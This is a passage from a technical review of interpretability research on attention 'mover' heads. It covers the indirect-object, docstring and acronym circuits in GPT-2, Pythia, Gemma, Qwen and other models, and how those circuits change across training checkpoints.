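4. Heads 3.0 and 3.6, the argument movers, attend from the last position to all the arguments in the definition, but about twice as strongly to "shape". They copy it into the prediction.

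Head 1.4 therefore has two functions in the same prompt. The match between steps 2 and 3 determines where the argument movers attend, because "shape" and the last position both carry a record of "size".

The preference for "shape" is weak. If "shape" receives twice as much attention as each of the five other arguments, it gets only 2/7, or 29%, of the attention on arguments, which is consistent with the small logit difference.

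In step 3, head 1.4 has to choose between two names, since "state" also follows a ":param". It mostly attends to the more recent one, "size", and Heimersheim and Janiak traced this preference to head 0.4. If a head scores the current token and all earlier ones equally, then at position n each token receives

A = 1/n

so its attention to the first token of the text shrinks as n grows. Head 0.4 behaves roughly like this, and its output therefore indicates how far into the text a word is. When Heimersheim and Janiak swapped head 0.4's attention patterns at "state" and "size", head 1.4 preferred "state" instead. Swapping the positional embeddings, the vectors that the model adds to its input to encode position, made little difference.

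### How much of the behavior the circuit explains

Heimersheim and Janiak say that their circuit recovers at most half of the model's performance. They tested eight heads (0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 1.2, 1.4, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.6) by replacing the outputs of all other heads with their outputs on an altered prompt. Accuracy was 42%, which is 25 points above chance. The full model is 39 points above chance, so the eight heads recover 64% of its advantage. But removing heads 0.0 and 2.2 from the full model raised its accuracy to 72%, which is 55 points above chance, and the eight heads recover only 45% of that larger advantage.

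Other heads also contribute. Adding head 1.0 to the circuit raised accuracy to 48%, and then adding heads 0.1 and 2.3 raised it to 58%, slightly above the intact model's accuracy.

The circuit looks worse by logit difference. Conmy and colleagues, including Heimersheim, measured 0.48 for the full model and −0.62 for the eight heads, so with those heads a wrong argument scored higher on average than the right one. The difference fell to −1.6 when they kept only the connections between those heads that Heimersheim and Janiak had proposed. These may be the right heads, but the proposed connections leave out much of what the model uses.

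Conmy and colleagues also searched for a circuit automatically with ACDC, an algorithm that works backward from the output and deletes each connection whose removal barely changes the result. One run kept 98 of the model's 1,377 connections and reached a logit difference of 0.32. A smaller circuit of 34 connections had a logit difference of −1.7, but it still contained both argument movers and heads 0.5, 1.4 and 2.0, along with the extra head 1.0.

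ACDC and the method in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) both left out heads 0.2 and 0.4. This isn't strong evidence against the roles described above, because the altered prompts change the argument names but keep ":param" and the layout of the text. Patching would therefore miss heads that track only those features.

### Comparing the docstring circuit with IOI

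| Step | IOI in GPT-2 small | Docstrings in the four-layer model |
|---|---|---|
| Record what came before | Previous-token heads mark the token after the first "John" | Heads 1.4 and 2.0 mark "shape" as coming after "size" |
| Use the repetition | Duplicate-token and induction heads locate the first "John" | Head 1.4 brings "size" from the docstring to the last position |
| Guide the movers | Inhibition heads steer them away from "John" | The record of "size" steers them toward "shape" |
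| Copy | Name movers copy "Mary" | Argument movers copy "shape" |

The copying step is much the same in both models. Late heads attend from the last position to several candidates, most strongly to one, and raise that one's score. The evidence that the argument movers copy is weaker, because it comes from patching and attention patterns rather than a copy score. But the patching is more informative than usual. Heads 3.0 and 3.6 are in the toy model's last layer with no MLP after them, so they can only affect the prediction directly.

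The selection step differs from the one in IOI, where the repeated name is the one to avoid. In the docstring, the repeated name, "size", shows where the answer is, much as the repeated object does in the color task. Heimersheim and Janiak found a small effect that resembles inhibition. Head 1.2, a duplicate-token head, makes the argument movers attend less to the names in the docstring, so they are less likely to copy "size" again. This changes the logit difference by about 0.12 at those positions. Head 1.2 acts where the repeated name is, whereas the inhibition heads in GPT-2 small act on the movers' queries at the end of the prompt.

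One could also describe the argument movers as an extended kind of induction head, since they attend to what followed an earlier "size". An ordinary induction head matches the current token, here ":param", but the argument movers match a name that head 1.4 has copied to that position. They share with name movers this separation between finding the clue and copying the answer.

The docstring study is more independent evidence than the color task because it wasn't a search for a second IOI. But the answer is in the function definition, and only attention heads can move it from there to the final position, so some form of mover was almost guaranteed. It was less certain that earlier heads would determine which argument to copy and that separate heads in the last layer would copy it. Since the toy model and GPT-2 small were trained separately, the result shows that two models have heads with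 the same role. It can't show that any head in GPT-2 small copies anything besides names.

### Acronyms in GPT-2 small

In *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo traced how GPT-2 small continues a prompt such as "The Cane Knee Lender (" with "CKL". They built 800 prompts from unrelated nouns so that the model couldn't have memorized the acronyms. Every noun splits into two tokens, its capital letter and the rest of the word. Each letter of the acronym is a separate token, so the model makes three predictions per prompt, each from a different position.

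GPT-2 small does this well. The right letter scored an average of 2.22 logits higher than the highest-scoring wrong letter, which makes it about nine times as likely. This measure is more demanding than the one for IOI because it compares the right letter with all the other capitals.

To find the heads responsible, García-Carrasco and colleagues changed the word whose initial the model had to predict, for example from "Lender" to "Tandem", and patched in the resulting activations. Heads 8.11, 9.9, 10.10 and 11.4 mattered for all three letters. At each step they usually attend to the capital letter of the next word, so the researchers called them letter movers. Heads 1.0, 2.2, 4.11 and 5.8 help the letter movers attend to the right word.

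These eight heads matched the full model's performance when the researchers replaced every other head's output with its average over the dataset. Head 8.11 had the largest effect. Adding it alone to an empty circuit raised the logit difference for the third letter from about −1 to about 2. However, all the prompts have the same layout, so the averages still contain information about where each word is. The eight heads might do less well without that information.

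### What the letter movers copy

García-Carrasco and colleagues tested whether the heads' weights copy letters by passing the encodings of capital letters through their output-value matrices. When they added the results for all four letter movers, a letter with a space before it, such as the " K" in " Knee", promoted the same letter both with and without the space. The model must predict the version without the space, which is a different token, so a strict test of copying would count promoting it as a failure.

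Letters without a space before them didn't produce the same clear pattern, so these heads may not copy every token equally well. But unlike the copy score, this test skipped the first MLP, which could explain the missing pattern.

The combined result is also weak evidence about any one head. Tested alone, 8.11 showed only a slight tendency to copy letters, and the paper doesn't report 9.9 separately. The evidence for 8.11 is better on actual prompts, where it raised a capital letter's score more when it attended to that letter more. Patching 9.9's output lowered the score of the right letter, and the head generally attended more to the right capital than to the other two. But its attention was noisier than 8.11's, and some of its effect could pass through the two letter movers in later layers, since activation patching doesn't isolate the direct path.

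In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) separately checked whether heads with the same label do the same job. For each pair of heads in a circuit, they exchanged the query and key weights, then separately the output and value weights, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Exchanging two heads with the same function should change little. They summarized the results with a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when heads are closer to their own group than to other groups. The published groups scored 0.16 for acronyms and 0.21 for IOI, compared with −0.18 and −0.28 for random groups. These scores weakly support the groupings. They exchanged heads only within the same circuit, so the results don't show whether a name mover could replace a letter mover.

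### How position guides the letter movers

To predict the second and third letters, the model can use the letter it has just produced. After "(CK", the "K" indicates that "Knee" is done and "Lender" is next. Replacing "CK" with unrelated letters hurt performance more than replacing the earlier words did, so the model relies mainly on the previous letter.

A weaker route also runs through the words themselves. Heads 1.0, 2.2 and 4.11 carry information about the "K" of "Knee" to the "L" of "Lender", and heads 5.8, 8.11 and 10.10 then move it to the end of the prompt. This resembles the docstring circuit, where the position of "shape" holds a record of "size". In both cases the model uses the previous item to find the next one, though García-Carrasco and colleagues don't show that the letter movers match the two records in the same way.

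The first letter is harder because the heads have no earlier letter to guide them. The obvious source of information is positional embeddings, yet swapping those of the first and third capitals barely changed where the letter movers attended. García-Carrasco and colleagues then tried the mechanism that Heimersheim and Janiak had found in the toy model. In heads that seemed to carry positional information, they swapped the first capital's attention to the start of the text with the third capital's. This had a much larger effect. With the positional embeddings swapped as well, head 8.11 shifted its attention from the first word to the third when predicting the first letter.

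Swapping neighboring words had little effect, and the 1/n rule suggests why. With a start token and "The" before them, the three capitals are at positions 3, 5 and 7, where a head that attends equally to all tokens would give the start token 0.33, 0.20 and 0.14 of its attention. The first and third values differ most, so swapping them distorts the signal most. Even that swap had less effect on the second and third letters of the acronym, as expected if the model predicts them mainly from the previous letter.

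### Which letter movers also copy names?

The acronym heads compare with the IOI circuit as follows:

| Head | Role in acronyms | Role in IOI |
|---|---|---|
| 8.11 | Letter mover | None |
| 9.9 | Letter mover | Name mover |
| 10.10 | Letter mover | Backup name mover |
| 11.4 | Letter mover | None |
| 5.8 | Brings information about the words to the end | Weaker induction head |
| 2.2 and 4.11 | Previous-token heads | Previous-token heads |
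| 1.0 | Previous-token head | None |

Head 9.9 is the clearest case of reuse, and of the strictest kind, because it both copies "Mary" on IOI and helps predict "L" from "Lender". The other two name movers, 9.6 and 10.0, aren't among the letter movers.

Head 10.10 is only a backup on IOI, but on acronyms it is one of the main movers in the intact model. This suggests that some backups may be movers used mainly in other tasks, which would explain them without dropout. One head is not enough evidence to establish this.

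The number of shared movers is not itself remarkable. Layers 8 to 11 contain 48 heads, of which 11 are name movers or backups. Four heads chosen at random from those layers would include

4 × 11 / 48 ≈ 0.9

of them on average, and would include at least two about 22% of the time. The case for reuse rests on what 9.9 and 10.10 do in each task, so it matters that nobody has reported a separate letter-copying score for either.

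The overlap between the whole circuits is harder to attribute to chance. Five of the eight acronym heads are among the 26 in the IOI circuit, while random selection from all 144 heads would give about 1.4. The Jaccard index is only 5/29, or 17%, mostly because the IOI circuit is much larger. Three of the five shared heads help the model find the answer rather than copy it. The two previous-token heads have the same role in both circuits, and head 5.8 may too. From the "K" in "(CK", it attends partly to the rest of "Knee", which is what an induction head would do if it treated "K" with and without a space as the same letter. The inhibition heads don't appear in the acronym circuit, and they are also absent from the color circuit in GPT-2 medium.

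Haklay and colleagues list the most important letter mover, 8.11, also among the heads that bring the starting year to the end of the prompt in GPT-2 small's greater-than circuit. It isn't in the IOI circuit, and its depth may explain why. Two of the four inhibition heads, 8.6 and 8.10, are in the same layer, so 8.11 can't receive their signals about which name to avoid.

In a pronoun task, another IOI head moves something other than a name. Conmy and colleagues describe work by Mathwin and colleagues on how GPT-2 small continues "So Sarah is a really nice person, isn't" with "she". Heads 9.7 and 10.9 supply the pronoun by attending to "is", where earlier components have gathered information about Sarah's gender. Head 9.7 is a backup name mover on IOI, but here it can't be copying a word, since "she" doesn't appear in the prompt.

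## The same heads in larger and smaller models

Head 9.9 helps GPT-2 small with both names and letters, but a head with the same number in a separately trained model need not have the same function. Researchers must therefore find the mover heads in each model before they can test whether it reuses them. Most studies only find the heads, so the evidence that other models have movers is stronger than the evidence that those movers serve several tasks.

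### Matching heads without shared numbers

Researchers can match heads between models by their direct effect on the answer, by what they copy, and by which earlier heads control their attention. Tigges and colleagues used all three to compare Pythia models, working backward from the output:

1. They path-patched every head to the logits. Among the heads that affected the answer, they counted those with a copy score above 10% as name movers and those with a copy suppression score above 10% as copy suppression heads.
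2. They then looked for heads that affect the name movers. Such a head counted as an inhibition head if removing its position signal, but not its token signal, had three effects: it lowered the logit difference, reduced the movers' attention to the right name, and increased their attention to the wrong one.
3. Finally, they looked for heads that affect the inhibition heads. These counted as induction or duplicate-token heads if they scored above average on tests with repeated sequences. Tigges and colleagues also inspected their attention patterns by hand.

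The copy suppression score comes from McDougall and colleagues' study of head 10.7. It measures how well suppression alone explains a head's effect on ordinary web text. The researcher keeps only the part of the head's output that lowers the scores of words it attends to, and only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model is most inclined to predict. An average replaces the rest. The score is

1 − D_kept / D_average

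where D_kept is how far the model's predictions move from normal after this change, and D_average is how far they move when an average replaces the head's whole output. A score of 1 means that suppression accounts for everything the head does.

Some of the criteria are stricter than others. Many heads will score above average on a test of repetition, so the last step relies mostly on path patching and manual inspection. The second step could miss inhibition heads that send only a token signal. The 10% cutoff for copying is low, so the label "name mover" is looser in Pythia than in GPT-2 small.

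### GPT-2 large and GPT-2 XL

In GPT-2 medium, the indirect-object and colored-objects tasks share most of their mover heads. In a preliminary check of the two larger GPT-2 models, Merullo and colleagues path patched each head to the logits and listed the ten most important heads for each task. This covers only the last step of the circuit, so it can't show whether the tasks also share the heads that detect repetition or direct the movers' attention in those models.

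In GPT-2 large, the two lists have five heads in common: 21.8, 22.0, 23.13, 26.14 and 27.17. All five are movers. The model has 720 heads, so two random sets of ten would share

10 × 10 / 720 ≈ 0.14

heads on average. All the listed heads are in layers 20 to 32, but even if both sets came only from those layers, the expected overlap would be about 0.4. GPT-2 large therefore clearly reuses some movers, though the Jaccard index of the two lists is only 5/15, or 33%.

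In GPT-2 XL, the lists have no heads in common, as would be expected by chance: two random sets of ten from 1,200 heads would share about 0.08 on average. But when Merullo and colleagues examined what the IOI heads do on the color task, they found that 35.17, 36.17, 38.12 and 39.4 act as movers on both tasks, and 39.9 acts as a negative mover on both. None of these five heads is among the ten that matter most for colors.

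Merullo and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more paths through its network, so two tasks are less likely to use exactly the same heads. A fixed cutoff, such as the top ten heads, would exaggerate this effect. Ten heads are 1.4% of the heads in GPT-2 large but only 0.8% of those in GPT-2 XL, and if copying is spread across more heads, the top ten will account for less of it.

For example, suppose 40 movers contribute almost equally to both tasks, so that small differences determine which ten rank highest for each. The two top tens would share

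10 × 10 / 40 = 2.5

heads on average, even though all 40 movers serve both tasks. A cutoff based on total effect, such as the smallest set of heads that accounts for 80% of it, would avoid this problem because the list would grow as the work spread out.

The cutoff probably doesn't explain the whole result for GPT-2 XL. With 40 equally important movers, the two lists of ten would share no heads only about 4% of the time. It would take about 100 such movers to raise that to a third. Also, nine of the ten IOI heads are in layer 35 or later, compared with two of the ten color heads, and small random differences in ranking wouldn't produce such a gap. GPT-2 XL seems to have movers that can copy both names and colors, but it seems to rely mainly on different heads for the two tasks.

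Removing the four shared movers while the model answers color questions would show how much it depends on them, unless other heads compensated.

### IOI heads in Pythia

The Pythia models differ in size but share an architecture and training data, which makes them useful for studying scale. Tigges and colleagues used 70 example sentences to compare the IOI circuits in models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They left out the 70-million-parameter model because it doesn't learn the task.

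By the end of training, all the models Tigges and colleagues analyzed use name movers, copy suppression heads and inhibition heads, and the inhibition heads guide the name movers as they do in GPT-2 small. Tigges and colleagues also tracked how much each step contributes through training, and these measures are high in the larger models as well as the smallest.

The smallest model is the only one with no duplicate-token heads in its circuit. It relies on induction heads to detect the repeated name. Those heads could be enough, since in GPT-2 small both types supply information about that name. A model can therefore carry out the same general steps without one type of head.

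A larger difference is that the heads that lower a word's score hurt performance in GPT-2 small, where they are called negative movers, but improve it in Pythia, where they are called copy suppression heads. Tigges and colleagues explain that Pythia already strongly predicts both names when these heads act, and the heads lower the score of the name that appears more often, which is the wrong answer.

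The same mechanism could explain both results. In GPT-2 small, name movers 9.6 and 9.9 promote "Mary" before head 10.7 acts, so 10.7 suppresses "Mary". If the two names are still about equally likely when a copy suppression head acts, the extra mention of "John" can make the head suppress "John" more than "Mary". A search that matched heads only by whether they help or hurt the answer would miss this similarity.

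Like head 19.1 in GPT-2 medium, Pythia's copy suppression heads lower the score of the repeated name and don't rely on the same guidance as the ordinary movers.

Larger Pythia models also tend to have larger circuits. For each model, Tigges and colleagues found the smallest circuit that preserved at least 80% of its performance and counted the heads and MLPs in it. The correlation between model size and this count, averaged over training, was 0.72 for IOI and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the other three tasks. With only six models, a correlation of 0.72 would arise by chance about one time in ten, so it is weak evidence on its own. The similar results on the other tasks strengthen the evidence somewhat, although all four tasks use the same six models.

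Tigges and colleagues attribute the growth in circuit size to more heads taking on the same roles, rather than to heads becoming more specialized. That fits the idea that copying spreads over more heads in GPT-2 XL. Better performance probably doesn't explain the growth, since all the models except the weakest end training with similar scores on IOI.

Tigges and colleagues left out the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models when extracting circuits because of the computation required. The consistency of the circuits is better evidence about the effect of size than about transformers in general, because the same training data could lead all the Pythia models to the same solution. It also isn't evidence that one head serves several tasks, because the study included three other tasks but didn't test whether Pythia's name movers copy anything besides names.

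### Models trained only on IOI

*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) shows that a much simpler circuit than the one with movers and inhibition heads can solve a stripped-down version of IOI. The model has one layer with two attention heads and no MLPs, and it gets every example right. This matters because if every possible solution to IOI needed movers and inhibition heads, finding them in a new model would reveal little about how models learn.

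Each input is a sequence of two different names, a repeat of one of them, and a marker, rather than a sentence. The model then has to supply the other name. Six names give 6 × 5 × 2 = 60 sequences. Every training batch contained all 60, so the perfect score doesn't show that the model can handle new names or sentence structures.

Adhikari found that the first head attends about equally to the first two names and adds both to the prediction. The second head writes mainly in the direction of the right name minus the wrong one. If r and w are the vectors for the right and wrong names, the sum is roughly

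(r + w) + (r − w) = 2r

so the wrong name cancels out. The division of labor isn't perfectly clean, because the second head also promotes the right name to some extent.

A model with one head gives each of the two names a probability of about 50%. This makes sense if the head can only add both names or subtract both. Adding them promotes both, while subtracting them puts both below the four names that aren't in the sequence. A second head lets the model add the name at one position and subtract the name at another.

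Neither head works like a name mover in GPT-2 small. The first copies, but it promotes both names equally, so it contributes nothing to the logit difference. The second can't find the unrepeated name by comparing the names. In a one-layer model of this kind, the attention score for a name is the sum of one term for the name and one for its position, and neither term depends on whether the name occurs again. Adhikari's averages show the second head attending more to the right name than to the first mention of the wrong one, but a head that simply attended more to some names than to others could produce the same averages.

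A model with two layers and one head per layer also solves the task, and it resembles GPT-2 small a little more because the second head depends on the first. When Adhikari removed the first layer's output from the second head's queries, accuracy fell by about 100%. Removing it from the values lowered accuracy by 93%, and removing it from the keys by 27%. The 2025 preprint therefore emphasizes queries and values, but Adhikari's 2026 abstract describes the interaction as primarily between queries and keys.

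These small models show that the symbolic task doesn't require the GPT-2 circuit, but a model trained on ordinary text might not be able to use the same shortcut, because it must also recognize when a sentence calls for a name and which words are names. Adhikari suggests that circuits in large models may be more complex because those models learn many tasks at once. On this view, GPT-2 has separate heads for detecting repetition, guiding attention and copying partly because it can use them for other tasks. One could test this by training otherwise identical models on IOI alone and on IOI mixed with other copying tasks, then checking whether only the mixed-task models develop general mover heads.

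### Gemma, Qwen, Llama and multilingual models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have applied IOI to newer models, but few identify individual movers and test whether they copy. *Test, then Route* (2026) does both in Google's Gemma-3-4B. The paper is mainly about how models follow conditional rules stated in the prompt. It describes heads that test whether the condition holds and others that route the result to the output, and compares both groups with the ten strongest IOI movers.

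Three of the ten movers (23.3, 26.3 and 29.4) are also routing heads, and none are in the layers that test the condition. This resembles the pattern in GPT-2 medium, where tasks with different early steps share some of the heads that deliver the answer. But Gemma-3-4B has only eight heads per layer, so two random sets of ten heads from its last twelve layers would share about one. An overlap of three is therefore only mildly surprising.

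The movers are also weak. The strongest one accounts for 27% of the swing in the model's answer. Three of the ten have a copy score of zero, so they may not be movers in the sense used for GPT-2 small. *Test, then Route* calls the comparison suggestive rather than decisive.

Maka and colleagues tested every head in the multilingual EuroLLM 1.7B on 10,000 English IOI sentences, using only names that the model encodes as a single token. They redirected each head's attention, so their results don't show which heads normally copy the name.

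Measuring the damage from removing a head leaves its role just as uncertain. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) ablated heads in three Qwen2.5 models and three Pythia models, including the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model that Tigges and colleagues left out. He counted how many heads he had to remove to eliminate 80% of the logit difference, starting with those whose removal did the most damage.

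| Model | Logit difference before ablation | Layer of the most damaging head | Heads removed to cause 80% damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.29 | 8 of 12 | 5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.41 | 12 of 24 | 2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.55 | 16 of 32 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.39 | 23 of 24 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.37 | 0 of 28 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.79 | 0 of 28 | 1 |

*Layers count from zero, so layer 23 of 24 is the last.*

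Venkatesh concludes that a model's attention design matters more than its size. Every head in Pythia has its own keys and values, while groups of six or seven heads share them in Qwen2.5. He notes that ablating a shared set disrupts the whole group. One ablation in Qwen is therefore not equivalent to one in Pythia, and the concentration in a single "head" may come largely from the method. The two families also differ in training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of attention design.

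The most damaging heads in the two larger Qwen models are in layer 0, which is too early for a name mover because no other head has yet marked the repeated name. They could detect the repetition, as head 0.1 does in GPT-2 small. But ablating a shared set of keys and values in the same layer also cuts accuracy on factual questions by more than 90%, so part of that layer seems necessary for much more than IOI.

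The Pythia heads whose removal does the most damage are around the middle of the network. In GPT-2 medium, the inhibition heads are in the middle and the movers come later. These Pythia heads may likewise guide the movers rather than copy names, especially since the movers could rank lower if backup heads hide the effect of removing them. Venkatesh didn't test for copying, and he ranked the heads using only 20 sentences. The models' preference for the right name was also weak, with the Pythia models making it between 1.3 and 1.7 times as likely as the wrong one.

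Performance on IOI can vary greatly with the prompts and the measure. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the repeated one in only 57% of the study's prompts, and ranked it first among all words in 13%. Wang and colleagues found that the right name had the higher probability in 99.3% of theirs. The 2026 study therefore looks for the familiar types of IOI head in Pythia 1B and two OLMo models, on the grounds that reliable performance starts at about that size. Tigges and colleagues, who used Wang and colleagues' sentence generator, found that even Pythia-160M learns the task. A difference between two models' circuits could therefore come from the prompts rather than the models.

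Another approach is to look for shared structure without identifying heads. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, studied IOI in three GPT-2 models, Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 9B and Qwen2.5 32B. He argues that tracing circuits head by head has not worked well beyond smaller models. He instead searched the residual stream for what he calls a core, a small set of directions that carries the information needed for the task.

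All six models have two cores. One is at the second mention of the repeated name, a quarter to halfway through the layers. The other is at the last position, about three-quarters of the way through or later. Together, they need only 16 to 143 dimensions. Keeping only these dimensions at the two positions preserved nearly perfect performance on new names and sentences. Removing them reduced performance toward chance, and reversing either core made the model choose the wrong name.

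Schiffman then fitted a linear map that predicts the state of the second core from the first. When he changed the first core, a model's own map predicted 77% of the resulting change in the second, on average. A map from another model predicted 60% after he aligned the two models' coordinates, compared with 0% when he shuffled the alignment.

The two positions match those where the GPT-2 small circuit detects the repetition and copies the name. This is good evidence that models from different families process IOI in similar stages. But any number of heads could write to the same directions, so the result doesn't show that copying in Llama or Qwen is concentrated in a few movers. Elhelo and Geva found name-copying heads in Llama-3.1 8B, but they identified these heads from their weights rather than from an IOI circuit.

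The newer studies differ in how closely they examine individual heads:

| Study | Models | What it identifies on IOI | Test of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Test, then Route* | Gemma-3-4B | Ten individual movers | Copy score, zero for three heads |
| Maka and colleagues | EuroLLM 1.7B | Heads that change the answer when forced to attend elsewhere | None |
| Venkatesh | Pythia, Qwen2.5 | Heads whose removal does the most damage | None |
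| Li and Subramani | Gemma 2, Llama-3.2, Qwen3 | Whole circuits and their overlap, plus attention patterns of three shared heads | None |
| Schiffman | GPT-2, Llama-3.1, Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 | Directions in the residual stream | None for individual heads |

GPT-2 small remains the standard reference for individual IOI heads. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding circuits, checks six search algorithms against the known heads in that model because researchers first established the circuit there. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, also bases its description of the task on GPT-2 small's four inhibition heads and their position and token signals. Good results on such tests don't show that a method would find the movers in a newer model, for which there is no comparable list of heads.

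## Mover heads over the course of training

Heads keep the same numbers across a model's checkpoints, so researchers can follow a single head through training. A head's role can change after it forms. In Pythia-160M, Tigges and colleagues found a head that copied names for less than a tenth of training and then stopped, while the model stayed just as good at IOI.

### Following circuits through 154 checkpoints

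Each Pythia model trained on about 300 billion tokens, in 143,000 steps of 2.1 million tokens each. Its developers saved 11 checkpoints up to step 512 and then one every 1,000 steps. At each checkpoint, Tigges and colleagues used EAP-IG on 70 IOI prompts to search circuits with up to 5% of all connections for the smallest one that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. They report that larger sets of prompts didn't give significantly better results.

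The 80% target is relative to the model's performance at that checkpoint. If an untrained model has a logit difference of 0.05, a circuit needs to reach only 0.04, and many unrelated sets of components could do that by chance. Tigges and colleagues therefore say that circuits found before a model learns the task are generally not meaningful.

They computed a copy score for every head in each circuit, added up the scores at each checkpoint, and scaled the total relative to the model's other checkpoints. The resulting curves show when copying is strong or weak for a given model, but not how many heads do it.

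### When name movers appear

Induction heads appear first, soon after 2 billion tokens in most of the models. Name movers follow between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the rise in IOI performance. Copy suppression heads appear over the same period, but how quickly they form and how strong they are vary more from model to model.

These dates are approximate because the checkpoints between 2 and 8 billion tokens are about 2 billion tokens apart. A model whose movers formed at 4.5 billion tokens and one whose movers formed at 6 billion could look the same.

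Tigges and colleagues are fairly confident that the new heads cause the new ability, because these heads contribute most to the answer and appear as performance rises. They also suggest that very large models don't learn IOI sooner because the heads can form only so fast. The 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models learn it at about the same pace as Pythia-160M, and more slowly than the models in between. The models may learn common skills at similar times because they were all trained on the same data, in which the relevant examples appear equally often.

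The timing is weaker evidence of cause than it seems, because the copying curve includes only heads in the IOI circuit. A head could learn to copy names long before the model uses it on IOI, but the curve would rise only when the head joined the circuit. Scoring every head in the model at every checkpoint would distinguish when heads learn to copy from when they join the circuit. If copying came first, the later step would be learning where the mover heads should attend. A stronger test would prevent heads from copying during part of training and check whether this delays IOI performance.

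### Head 4.6 and its replacements

In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 becomes a name mover after about 4 billion tokens (roughly step 2,000) and suddenly stops being one at about 30 billion (roughly step 14,000). It is a name mover for roughly 9% of training. Performance on IOI doesn't drop when the head stops, and other heads take its place.

A similar change happens among successor heads, which raise the score of the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", and contribute to the greater-than task. The main successor head in Pythia-160M, head 5.9, loses this behavior toward the end of training, while head 11.0 gets better at it.

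A head could stop acting as a name mover in two ways. The head's output-value matrix could change so that it no longer copies names, or the head could keep this ability but stop contributing to IOI. If Tigges and colleagues scored head 4.6 only while it was in the circuit, as they did for the curves across models, the two cases would look alike. The difference matters for reuse because in the second case the head might still copy words in other tasks.

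How the handover works is also unknown. Tigges and colleagues think self-repair may contribute but leave the mechanism to future work. Other heads may already have been able to copy names before head 4.6 stopped, like the backup heads in GPT-2 small. Or they may have learned to copy only as head 4.6 declined, because training corrected the errors its decline would otherwise have caused. Removing head 4.6 shortly before it stops copying would help distinguish these possibilities. If its eventual replacements immediately started copying, they were ready in advance.

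The head's early position may be one reason for the change. It is in the fifth of 12 layers, so only four earlier layers can detect the repeated name and produce a signal for the mover, while a later head can use more information. This is speculation, and the paper describes in detail the replacement of only one name mover in one model.

### Measuring whether the algorithm stays the same

If different heads copy the name at different points in training, the model might also be solving IOI in a different way. To find out, Tigges and colleagues worked out the algorithm at the end of training. They then measured how much of each step the algorithm's types of head explained at checkpoints after all those types had appeared. They tested every such checkpoint for Pythia-160M and about a third of the available ones for larger models.

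Each measure is a ratio of path-patching effects:

share = (sum of |effect| for heads of the expected types) / (sum of |effect| for all heads that could affect this step)

The vertical bars mean that a head counts by the size of its effect, whether it helps or hurts the answer.

| Step | Heads of the expected types | What they affect | What would lower the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Name movers and copy suppression heads | The logits | Other heads start to determine the answer |
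| Guidance | Inhibition heads | The name movers | Another kind of signal starts to direct the movers |
| Detection | Induction and duplicate-token heads | The inhibition heads | Inhibition heads start to rely on other information |

If an early layer began to compute the right name and a late head only passed on the result, instead of copying the name from its place in the sentence, that head would probably fail the copying test and the first share would fall. The second share would fall if the movers began to rely on something like the content gatherers in the color task, which indicate what to copy rather than what to avoid. The third would fall if the inhibition heads began to use a cue other than repetition, such as the grammar of the sentence.

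None of this happened to a noticeable degree. The first share stayed above 70%, and all three were generally above 50%. The shares didn't shift sharply when individual heads changed roles, including when head 4.6 stopped copying. This is good evidence that the model kept the same broad sequence of steps.

A category's share can stay stable while the mix of heads within it changes. The first measure combines heads that copy the right name with heads that suppress the wrong one. In a hypothetical case, name movers account for 50% of the direct effect at one checkpoint and copy suppression heads for 25%. If these figures later became 20% and 55%, the combined share would still be 75%, though the model had shifted from mostly copying to mostly suppressing. Likewise, the third measure wouldn't detect a switch from induction heads to duplicate-token heads.

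If inhibition heads account for 55% of the effect on the movers, the other 45% comes from heads that Tigges and colleagues didn't classify. What those heads do could also change between 20 billion and 200 billion tokens without changing the ratio. The measures start only once every type of head is present, so they can't show whether the model first solved IOI in some other way.

The low 10% cutoff for the copy score can also hide changes, since a Pythia head whose score fell from 90% to 15% would still count as a name mover. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that such thresholds can be arbitrary but argue that using the same one throughout makes checkpoints comparable. A fixed cutoff is reasonable for detecting a sudden change in the algorithm, but it could miss a gradual loss of copying.

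They also caution that the result may not extend beyond Pythia or to harder tasks. IOI is simple enough for a 160-million-parameter model to perform, and a more complex task might allow several algorithms, giving a model more chances to switch between them.

### How much the circuits change between checkpoints

Tigges and colleagues also directly compared the heads and MLPs in each checkpoint's circuit with those in earlier checkpoints' circuits, using a Jaccard index that gave recent checkpoints more weight. The circuits became fairly stable once the main types of head had formed, though less so in the two smallest models. On the task of completing a sentence with "he" or "she", the circuit changed considerably even late in training.

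In a second comparison, Tigges and colleagues measured how similar the circuit was to its final version over the course of training. Similarity rose but fluctuated, because components kept entering and leaving the circuit. When the team compared weighted connections instead, similarity changed more smoothly and stayed high toward the end.

This difference suggests that much of the turnover involves weak components. Suppose two circuits each contain 30 components and share the 25 strongest. Their Jaccard index is

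25 / (30 + 30 − 25) = 25/35 ≈ 0.71

even though only the five weakest differ. Components near the 80% cutoff can enter or leave after a tiny change in their scores, and with only 70 prompts, some of those changes may be noise. Repeating the search at one checkpoint with different prompts would show how much similarity to expect when the model hasn't changed at all.

Head 4.6 changed its behavior as well as its place on a list, so it isn't an example of this kind of noise. But a low Jaccard index between two checkpoints is not by itself evidence that a model has replaced its movers.

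### Consistency across examples in OLMo-2-1B

A head can also matter for some IOI sentences but not others at the same checkpoint. Li and Subramani measured consistency across examples at ten checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, an open model trained on about 4 trillion tokens. As in their main experiment, consistency is the share of an example's EAP-IG circuit that recurs across examples. Here, a component counted as recurring if it appeared in the circuits of at least 95% of 500 examples.

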